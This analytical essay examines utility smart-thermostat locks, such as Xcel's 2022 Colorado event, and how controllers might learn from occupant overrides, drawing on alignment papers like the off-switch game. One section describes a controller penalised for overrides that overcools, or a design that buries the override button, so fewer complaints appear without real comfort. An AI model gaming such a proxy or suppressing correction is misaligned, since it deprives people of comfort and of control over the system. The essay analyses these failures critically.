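On a hot Tuesday in August 2022, the utility Xcel Energy locked the smart thermostats of customers in its Colorado AC Rewards programme for several hours. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that 22,000 customers were affected, a figure Xcel confirmed. Boston 25 News gives the same figure for the programme's whole membership, so the lock seems to have covered nearly everyone in it. They were a small minority of Xcel's 1.3 million electricity customers in the state.

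One customer, Tony Talarico, found the thermostat at his partner's home fixed at 78 or 79°F. He had always been able to override similar messages before. On social media, some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F.

An air conditioner set to 79°F should not normally let a house reach 88°F. The customers may have measured the temperature in an upstairs room far from the thermostat, or their air conditioners may have been too weak for the heat that day. The utility may also have used duty-cycling, which means switching the air conditioner off and on at fixed intervals, for instance every 15 minutes. Xcel Energy's 2019 terms for the same programme in Minnesota allow both duty-cycling and a higher setpoint. In any of these cases, a limit on the setpoint would not have limited the temperature occupants experienced.

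Under the Minnesota terms, customers can leave a voluntary event at any time but can't leave a mandatory one. Xcel may call a mandatory event only after a Level 2 alert under the rules of NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid. Such an alert means that a power supplier can no longer meet its customers' expected needs. This trigger is fairly strict, since high prices alone would not justify a mandatory event.

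In 2022, Xcel promised Colorado customers on its website that they could opt out at any time, but warned that rare system emergencies might cause an event they could not override, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan utilities say their customers will control their own thermostats*. On its enrolment page, which covers Colorado, Xcel tells customers they can "opt out of any event, any time". Google's page for Xcel customers with Nest thermostats mentions critical events, but not that the utility may lock the thermostat during them. A customer who read only these two pages would reasonably expect an override to work.

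A similar complaint followed in August 2026. Kyri Baker, a Colorado customer, told the television station KUSA that she had wanted to set her thermostat to 75°F so her daughter could fall asleep, but could not set it below 79°F. Big 97.9's *Woman Blocked From Lowering Temperature By Thermostat Due To Grid Stress* (2026) quotes her as saying that she was "doing my part to help the grid" and felt penalised for it. The Daily Dot's *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* (2026) reports that she accepts that the programme is voluntary but argues that opting out should be easier for homes with infants or elderly people.

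There is less evidence for this case than for the 2022 one. The Daily Dot could not verify the video in which she described the warning, and neither outlet gives the number of customers affected or any reply from Xcel to her complaint. Big 97.9 links the case to Saver's Switch, an older programme that cycles air conditioners. KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) names AC Rewards, which fits a message on a thermostat better. Big 97.9 also mentions a request to save power from 3 to 10 p.m., but this matches a request Xcel Energy (2025) made a year earlier, so it may not describe the grid that evening.

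### Consent and complaint

Xcel defended locking customers' thermostats in 2022 by saying that they had chosen the programme for its incentives, a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, told Denver7 that it was the first lock in six years and that an unexpected outage in Pueblo had coincided with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. At those rates, someone who joined at the start would have received about $250 before the lock, which lasted one afternoon.

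The company also has a good fairness argument. If a shortage gets bad enough, a utility has to cut power to whole neighbourhoods in turn, which stops the air conditioners and fans of people who were never paid anything. Most people would prefer a house at 79°F to one without electricity.

Talarico had a smart thermostat and solar panels to save energy, but complained that he had no idea the utility could lock him out. He also disputed the word "emergency", which to him meant a danger to life, such as a massive wildfire.

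Some customers didn't know they were in a programme. In a follow-up report by Denver7, Thomas Nunley said he had never enrolled or received a reward, yet found his thermostat locked. Lisa Bledsoe thought her air conditioner had broken when her house reached 80°F, and paid $99 for a visit from a technician, who found nothing wrong. She had joined Saver's Switch about ten years earlier. While she believed the air conditioner was broken, she could not have objected to the utility's decision.

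Many customers told Denver7 that they would accept the interventions if they knew about them in advance, and Romine agreed that Xcel should look for ways to communicate better. Better communication seems the right place to start. Locking thermostats during a real shortage is defensible, but the utility should explain the lock at enrolment as prominently as the $100. Clear notice would not have helped Baker's daughter sleep, though, so the programme would also need an exception for households with urgent needs, perhaps limited to one or two uses a year so that it didn't become a general opt-out.

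The claim that locks are rare may also stop being true. Romine said in 2022 that Xcel might use its programmes more if the heat continued. According to a briefing from the Colorado General Assembly, high temperatures and a power-plant outage again led the company to issue an emergency alert in August 2025, though an alert doesn't necessarily involve a lock.

Utilities also face pressure to restrict opt-outs. In 2019, South Dakota's regulator asked why Xcel should pay customers who were free to opt out. Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019) replied that the company would track opt-outs and could remove customers who abused them. After Xcel's 2022 lock, at least one Michigan energy company said it would not do the same.

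### What the log contains after a lock

A locked thermostat has an override rate of zero, whatever the people in the house want. If Xcel's customers had behaved like those in Sarran and colleagues' study, who interrupted 12.9% of events, about 2,800 of the 22,000 homes would have overridden. The number might well have been higher on a day hot enough to strain the grid. An analyst who had only the setpoints would see 22,000 homes that kept the utility's setting, and could easily mistake this for an unusually successful event.

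People expressed their disagreement instead on social media, in calls to the company and in the local news. Neither the online complaints nor the news coverage can replace the missing override rate. Denver7 counted dozens of complaints online, far fewer than 2,800, but more people may have objected, since posting a complaint takes more effort than pressing a button and many people who were too hot probably just waited. News coverage tends to overstate the objections, because reporters look for the angriest customers and have no reason to interview a family that was out all afternoon.

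Customers who try to get around a lock may also have a reason to hide the attempt. Under the Minnesota terms, Xcel can remove a customer who tampers with the equipment and reclaim at least a year of credits. The rule protects the utility from people who take the credits and bypass the control, but it discourages a customer from explaining that they put an ice pack near the thermostat because a child couldn't sleep.

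Without a record of blocked thermostat changes, the public knows that Baker wanted 75°F only because she told a television station. A utility could keep the lock and still learn who objected by having the thermostat record the time of each blocked attempt and the temperature requested. The utility could then see whether most requests came from a few hot houses or began in many homes at a child's bedtime.

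## Using overrides to correct or learn the objective

When the resident of the imagined house set the thermostat to 73°F at 6:10 p.m., the software could have responded in three ways. The simplest is to obey once. The air conditioner starts, the setting lapses at 8 p.m., and the next event goes the same way. The software could also update a model of the household, for example by lowering its estimate of how warm the residents will let the living room get. Or it could give the controller a lower score for causing the override, so that over many events the controller learns to avoid settings people reject.

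Obeying an override once is enough for an unexpected dinner party, but if a baby's bedroom is too hot, somebody would have to override every event. Updating the objective or penalising overrides can solve that problem, but only if an override indicates what people will want next time.

### Updating a model of the household

To learn from an override, a designer has to know how likely different kinds of people are to override in the same conditions. Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker (2024), in *Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec*, estimated this from ecobee records. They sorted households into two types. Those they called Average turned the heating up when the indoor air was at 21.0°C (70°F), on average, and those they called Tolerant waited until it was at 19.2°C (67°F). For each type, they fitted a curve for the probability p that somebody raises the setpoint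 within the next hour:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a + b × T)))

T is the indoor temperature in degrees Celsius. For mornings and evenings, a is 17.8 and b is −1.03 in Average households, while a is 12.1 and b is −0.82 in Tolerant ones. At 18°C (64°F), the formula gives a 32% chance of an override in an Average household and 6.5% in a Tolerant one.

The researchers built these curves to simulate occupants, but a controller could also use them in reverse to work out which type it is dealing with. Suppose the two types are equally likely and somebody turns up the heating at 18°C. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the household is Average becomes:

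0.5 × 0.32 ÷ (0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.065) = 83%

An hour at 18°C without an override lowers the probability from 50% to 42%. An hour at 20°C (68°F) without one lowers it only to 49%, because neither type would be likely to override the thermostat at that temperature.

These calculations depend on the accuracy of the curves. The researchers started with 701 homes but kept only the 119 where people tended to turn the heating up when the air was colder. That makes sense for a study of discomfort, but a controller would often be used in homes like the other 582, where people may override out of habit or because they are going out, and it would wrongly treat those overrides as signs of discomfort. Even in the 119 homes, the curves underestimate overrides near 20°C, where most of them happened. The curves also leave out how long the room has been cold, which the thermal frustration model was meant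 to include.

### Penalising the controller

Liang, Say and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency*, put overrides directly into the score of a reinforcement-learning controller. Every 15 minutes, the controller decides whether to run the heating or cooling. An override takes effect at once, and the discomfort cost for that period is:

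- Σ wᵢ × |fₜ₋ᵢ|, if somebody overrides
- −ε, if somebody is home and doesn't override
- 0, if nobody is home

Here fₜ₋ᵢ is 1 or −1 if somebody overrode i periods ago, to turn the equipment on or off, and 0 if nobody did. The sum covers the previous 16 periods, or four hours. The weight wᵢ is e − exp(i/16), which falls from 1.65 for the most recent period to 0 for the oldest. The controller then tries to minimise

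β × discomfort cost + (1 − β) × energy cost

where β sets the importance of comfort, much like λ in the earlier examples.

If a resident overrides at 6 p.m. after an afternoon with no overrides, all the earlier values of f are 0, so the sum is 0 and the controller loses only the small credit ε. A second override at 6:15 adds a penalty of 1.65, and a third at 6:30 adds 3.24. The formula therefore penalizes repeated overrides far more than isolated ones, which is a reasonable way to treat a changed preference. But if a parent overrides once every evening because of the baby's room, each override also counts as isolated, since the previous one was 24 hours earlier. The controller could keep causing that override all summer with almost no penalty.

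Liang and colleagues tested the controller in a simulation that combined 30 days of occupancy records from a real home with weather and electricity prices from Melbourne. The simulated occupants always wanted 22°C (72°F), and their chance of overriding in any 15 minutes rose with the square of the difference from that temperature, reaching 100% at 3°C. Real people are much less responsive. At 18°C, about 3°C below the temperature at which they usually act, Quebec's Average households have a 32% chance of overriding in an hour.

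The abstract reports lower costs with comfort maintained or improved, but the comfort figures don't support the claim about comfort. On average across the tests, the learning controller left the temperature more than 3°C from the preferred one for 10.2% of the time that people were home. With a simple rule that held 22°C whenever somebody was in, the figure was only 3.1%. The simple rule had the advantage of starting with the right temperature, which the learning controller had to discover, but occupants would still have been less comfortable with the learning controller.

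### What a quiet event is worth

The second line of the discomfort formula, the credit of ε, treats silence as mild approval. This is doubtful because people act only when their discomfort exceeds the effort of acting. Suppose a resident would pay 10 cents per degree to make the next hour cooler, and finding the phone and opening the app feels like 25 cents' worth of trouble. At 2°F too warm, the discomfort is worth 20 cents and the resident does nothing. At 3°F, it is worth 30 cents and the resident overrides. From the log, a controller can't distinguish a comfortable resident from one who is 2°F too warm. If the same resident sprains an ankle and getting to the thermostat feels like 60 cents' worth of trouble, they won't override until the room is more than 6°F too warm.

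Silence still contains some information. Suppose a household is equally likely to be one of two types, one that overrides 5% of events and one that overrides 30%. The first type gets through four events without an override with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%, and the second with probability 0.70⁴, or 24%. After four quiet events, the probability that the household is the second type is:

0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.81) = 23%

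A utility that moved every household with four quiet events to a larger setback would therefore be wrong about nearly one in four of them. A single override is much stronger evidence than a single quiet event. If the household overrides the fifth event, the probability of the second type rises from 23% to 64%, and it would take about six more quiet events to bring it back to 23%.

The calculation also assumes that somebody was home to object. If both types are out for half of the events, as the Ontario households seemed to be for half of peak hours, and the 5% and 30% apply only when they are home, the probability that the household is the second type is 37% after four events without an override. This is another reason to be cautious about the small number of overrides under eco+. If the utility has locked the thermostat, neither type can override it, so the probability stays at 50% however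 many events pass.

Silence is useful evidence, since a fall from 50% to 23% is worth knowing, but it does not seem to count as permission, because people can agree only to something they know about and are free to refuse. A controller that raised the setback by 1°F after each quiet event and lowered it by 1°F after each override would keep pushing the temperature to the point where discomfort just outweighs the effort of objecting. The resident above would usually live about 2°F too warm, and about 6°F too warm with a sprained ankle, so people who find it harder to object would have hotter houses. A designer can use silence to decide whom to ask about a larger setback, but should get an answer before applying it.

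### How fewer overrides can mean worse control

A low override rate is a proxy objective, and a controller or designer can achieve it without making anyone more comfortable. It is an appealing target because it is easy to measure and people dislike having to correct a machine.

A controller penalized for overrides can avoid them by overcooling. Suppose the chance of an override in an hour is 5% at 75°F and 1% at 72°F, and holding 72°F costs an extra 10 cents an hour. If the designer sets the penalty for an override at $5, the lower temperature reduces the expected penalty by 4% of $5, or 20 cents an hour, so the controller cools the house to 72°F all afternoon. The residents may be slightly cold and paying for the extra cooling. They may respond by putting on a jumper, as many people in Pathak and colleagues' study did around thermostat changes, and the controller receives no penalty for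 that.

*CityLearn v2* (Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how reducing overcooling can trade off against comfort. The researchers used CityLearn, a simulator for testing controllers on groups of buildings, to train a controller for a single building's heat pump. They scored it on the distance from the setpoint and multiplied the penalty for cooling too far by a factor m. Raising m from 1 to 3 halved the average overcooling, from 0.4 to 0.2°C, and cut both electricity use and total discomfort by 3%. At an m of 12, electricity use was 12% lower than at an m of 1, but discomfort had almost doubled because the building was often too warm. The score didn't count overrides. A designer who replaced it with a count of overrides would lose the direct penalty for overcooling and would have to rely on people complaining about cold as readily as about heat.

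Another way to reduce overrides is to make the button harder to reach. The designer could move it two menus deeper into the app, add a screen asking the resident to reconsider, or stop telling people that an event is coming. In the example of the resident with the phone, raising the effort of overriding from 25 to 45 cents prevents every override below 5°F without making anyone cooler.

The simulation by Liang and colleagues quantifies this weakness. They trained the controller on occupants who could always respond to discomfort, then tested it with occupants whose chance of responding was capped at levels as low as 50%. The total cost fell slightly because fewer overrides lowered the discomfort cost. Average temperature errors hardly changed when the controller had perfect occupancy forecasts, and varied by up to about 12% when it had no occupancy information. The researchers present the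 stable cost as a sign of robustness, but the slight fall also means that the controller's score improved when occupants became less able or willing to object.

To guard against this, a designer can leave the override count out of the controller's score and use it as a warning, or pair it with a measure the controller can't influence as easily, such as occasional surveys of residents. The people who design the override button also shouldn't receive bonuses that depend on how rarely it is used.

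### Ten simulated homes in Quebec

The largest test of these ideas uses the Quebec curves. *Effects of occupant thermostat preferences and override behavior on residential demand response* (Kaspar, Nweye and colleagues, 2024) simulated ten electrically heated houses in Montreal over three winter months, with 25 demand-response events of three or four hours. During each event, the schedule lowered the setpoint by 1.1°C (2°F). A separate learning controller ran each home's heat pump. In one version, occupants could override the setpoint, and their new setting held for four hours. In another, they couldn't, and the researchers assumed they were comfortable within 2°C of the setpoint.

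During event hours, the homes used 17% less electricity with overrides and 22% less without them, compared with homes without any such control, so ignoring overrides would have overstated the saving by 5 percentage points. The differences between houses were larger. One house with overrides used 2% more electricity during events than it would have without the programme.

The published table records 692 overrides over the winter, of which 143, or 21%, fell within event hours. Those hours made up about 4% of the time, so occupants overrode roughly five times as often during events as one would expect from the hours alone. A seminar notice for this research, IBPSA-USA's *Effects of occupant thermostat override behavior on residential demand response*, gives the override rate as about 21% of events, but the 21% is a share of overrides. The table doesn't count the events with at least one override,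 and that number can't be inferred from the 143 overrides because some events had more than one. One home, for example, overrode 33 times in 25 events.

Despite the saving in event hours, the ten homes' total demand had a higher winter peak with the programme than without it. The researchers chose ten homes because that is the typical number sharing one transformer in Quebec, and a transformer has to cope with the highest load.

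As the controllers trained on the same two winters ten times, the number and size of overrides fell for both types of household. Nweye and colleagues report this as evidence that the controllers learned to account for individual preferences. But this learning required the equivalent of 20 winters with occupants whose preferences never changed and who overrode only in response to temperature. A real household would probably move or replace its thermostat within that time.

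The controllers also didn't learn from overrides in the way one might expect. Their score depended on how far the indoor temperature was from the current setpoint, with no penalty if the room was no more than 2°C below it. The average override in the Quebec records was only about 0.5°C. If the room is at 19°C and a resident raises the setpoint from 20°C to 20.5°C, the room is still only 1.5°C below the setpoint, so the controller gets no penalty and has no reason to add heat.

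Kaspar and colleagues decided against adding a penalty for each override because they feared it would make the heating swing more. The simulation already had this problem. In one house, the temperature fell below 16°C (61°F) and the occupants raised the setpoint several times, to 22°C (72°F). The house reached that temperature only hours later, just as the setpoint was returning to its scheduled level, so the controller had to correct for too much heat. The researchers acknowledge that without a penalty, occupants whose preferences change permanently have to rewrite the schedule themselves.

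### Matching ideas in AI alignment

AI alignment researchers have studied the same problem in more general terms. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written objective as evidence of what the designer wants, to be interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She tests it on grass and dirt and never thinks of lava, so her objective doesn't mention it, and a robot that follows the objective literally drives through the lava.

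Their method asks how likely the designer would have been to write this objective if she had really wanted something else:

P(written objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how good the resulting behaviour would be in the test situations under the true objective, and β is the designer's assumed skill. An objective that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour where there is no lava, so the robot can't infer from the written objective which one the designer meant. In a simulated grid world, a robot that kept both possibilities open and planned cautiously went around the lava.

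A comfort range has the same weakness. Suppose an engineer tests a limit of 79°F on healthy adults. The tests would have been identical if the intended rule were "stay below 79°F, or below 75°F if somebody is ill", so the written limit is no evidence against that rule. A cautious controller would use smaller setbacks whenever conditions differ from those in the tests. But those conditions include extreme heatwaves, when the grid most needs setbacks, so this caution would leave other people worse off.

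Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, deal with what happens once the system is running. They interpret corrections, demonstrations and even switching a robot off as choices from a set of options, where people are more likely to pick the options they value more:

P(choice) = exp(β × value of the choice) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

Here β measures how reliably people choose what is best for them. To apply the formula to an override, a designer has to decide what the resident's options were and what each would have led to. In the simplest version, the resident either overrides or does nothing. Suppose β is 1 and an override would make the resident's evening better by 1 unit. The formula gives a 73% chance that the resident overrides, so doing nothing would be fairly good evidence that the evening was fine. If the effort of overriding also makes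 the evening worse by 2 units, the net benefit is −1 and the chance falls to 27%. Even an uncomfortable resident would then probably do nothing, and a designer who ignores the effort will wrongly conclude that the resident was comfortable.

Jeon and colleagues warn that when the options a person is choosing among aren't stated, the designer may guess them wrongly. At home, those options include turning on a fan, opening a window or going out, as well as changing the thermostat. The designer also has to guess how long the person meant the new setting to last, as the early Nest's software did. When a person pushes a robot arm, the method spreads the correction smoothly over the rest of the movement. A thermostat could likewise treat an override at 6:10 p.m. as weaker evidence about what the person wants at 5:30 and 7 p.m., but smoothing can't determine whether the override applies to tomorrow.

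### Why uncertainty favours accepting correction

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a machine that serves a person would choose to let that person stop it. The machine is trying to benefit the person but is unsure whether a proposed action would. It can take the action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

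In demand response, the company that decides whether to allow overrides is in the machine's position. Suppose its software estimates that a setback has a 70% chance of leaving a household $1 better off, counting both the payment and the discomfort, and a 30% chance of leaving it $2 worse off, perhaps because somebody is ill. Imposing the setback is worth 0.7 × $1 − 0.3 × $2, or $0.10 on average, and cancelling it is worth nothing. If the residents can override the setback and do so exactly when it would harm them, the average is $0.70. Allowing the override is worth $0.60 more than imposing the setback because the residents know whether it would harm them and the company doesn't.

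People also make mistakes. If residents choose wrongly with probability q, whether the setback is good or bad for them, allowing overrides is worth 0.70 − 1.30q dollars. This is better than imposing the setback as long as residents are wrong less than 46% of the time. If the company is more confident, with a 95% chance of a $1 benefit and a 5% chance of a $2 loss, allowing overrides is better only if residents are wrong less than about 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that the case for deferring to a person gets stronger with uncertainty about what the person wants and weaker as the person's choices become less reliable. As an extreme case of unreliable choices, they give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

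Failing to act is a less serious mistake here. Residents who sleep through half of the harmful setbacks, but never cancel a good one, still get $0.40 on average instead of $0.10. Inertia makes the button less useful, but never worse than a lock.

The designer can't exploit this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. A controller with no information about what people want has no basis for proposing one setback over another, and the researchers found that unnecessary uncertainty reduced the machine's value.

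### Assumptions that thermostat users break

All three models assume that people are roughly rational and that their errors are random, with small errors more common than serious ones. But people who believe that a lower setpoint cools a room faster will set the thermostat too low every time, and probably by more on the hottest days. A model that assumes random errors would average over many such overrides and assign a high probability to the household preferring 68°F.

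Methods that learn an objective from overrides assume a single set of preferences that doesn't change. When two members of a household disagree, a controller that treats them as one person will learn a temperature that suits neither. Illness, a new baby or a hot summer can make last month's overrides misleading. A designer can give old overrides less weight, but the controller then also forgets lasting preferences that took a long time to learn, such as a preference about the baby's room.

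The off-switch game most clearly fails to apply when interests conflict. The machine in the game aims only to benefit the person at the switch, so being stopped by a well-informed person always serves its aim. A utility sets back thermostats partly to benefit the grid. If a resident overrides a setback during a shortage, the utility may correctly learn that the setback was bad for that resident and still have a reason to keep it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a second human as a complication for later work, and a demand-response programme involves thousands of people.

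Finally, the person in the game sees the proposal and can respond to it, which is often not true of occupants during a demand-response event. Inverse reward design also requires information about which situations the designer had in mind, and few thermostats come with a record of the homes in which engineers chose the default settings.

### Asking instead of inferring

A designer can avoid some of these problems by asking people what they want. Jayathissa, Quintana and colleagues (2020), in *Humans-as-a-sensor for buildings*, gave 30 people in Singapore smartwatches that let them report, in a few seconds, whether they would prefer to be warmer or cooler, along with their preferences for light and noise. The participants gave 4,378 responses over two weeks. Even with dozens of direct answers per person, temperature preferences were the hardest to predict. The best models built from these answers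 and sensor data scored 64% for temperature, 80% for light and 86% for noise.

Frequent questions are tiresome, so Tekler, Lei and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to ask fewer of them in *Enhancing personalised thermal comfort models with Active Learning for improved HVAC controls*. In active learning, the software chooses the questions it would learn most from. The researchers trained several versions of a model on different parts of the data, then asked for a person's preference only where the versions' predictions differed. After each round, they updated the model and found the temperatures at which each person was more likely to say "no change" than "cooler" or "warmer". The controller then picked the highest temperature that suited the most people.

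The study simulated the control, using 1,563 real preference votes from 58 people in a test room in Singapore. Active learning matched a model trained on all the votes while using 31% fewer of them. It cut cooling energy by 4.6% compared with a fixed setpoint of 27°C (81°F) and strong fans, while asking every question cut it by 3.5%. The reported satisfaction of 98.3% deserves less weight because it is the share of occupants the model predicted would be comfortable, and nobody tested that prediction with real occupants. The setpoint swung between 24.5 and 28°C (76 and 82°F) in the first week, while the model was still learning, and took more than a month to settle. Real occupants might have started overriding it before then.

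Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026) face a similar difficulty in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*. They used skin temperature, heart rate and weather to predict each person's preference, then trained three kinds of controller to keep predicted comfort high. Their data included no indoor temperatures or thermostat settings, so they tested the controllers in a simplified stand-in for a building. In such a test, a controller that exploits an error in the comfort model gets a high score, and only a real occupant could reveal that the room is uncomfortable.

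Personalisation could also be useful in demand response, where a utility usually gives every home the same setback. *Impact analysis of personalized thermostat demand response* used more than 151,000 interactions with ecobee thermostats to predict the effect of giving each home its own setback, based on a model of how its occupants respond to discomfort. The Quebec researchers similarly suggest larger setbacks for Tolerant homes. This should reduce overrides, but people who rarely override would get the least comfortable events. If they receive the same payment as everyone else, they have a good reason to start overriding, and once they do, their overrides no longer measure discomfort. Paying people more for larger setbacks would be fairer and would make their overrides a more reliable measure of discomfort.

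### Learning controllers in real houses

Trials in occupied homes show effects that the simulations leave out. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested two controllers that adjusted the heating setpoint of a heat pump in a real house. Model-predictive control kept the occupants acceptably comfortable. The learning controller kept the house cooler, especially while it was still adapting, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. The researchers estimate that installing the learning controller in another house would take about a third less engineering effort than installing model-predictive control. In effect, the occupants' discomfort replaced some of the engineers' work, which may be acceptable for volunteers but is harder to justify for tenants. One house is too few to say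 how often this would happen.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes a controller that was trained in a simulation of a Madrid home, then installed there without further training. It kept the rooms mostly within the desired temperatures during a few weeks of early spring, when the sun provided part of the heat. The occupants had set a separate comfort range for each zone and could change it over time. Because they could correct the objective directly, the controller didn't have to infer from an override whether a bedroom was too cold for one night or permanently.
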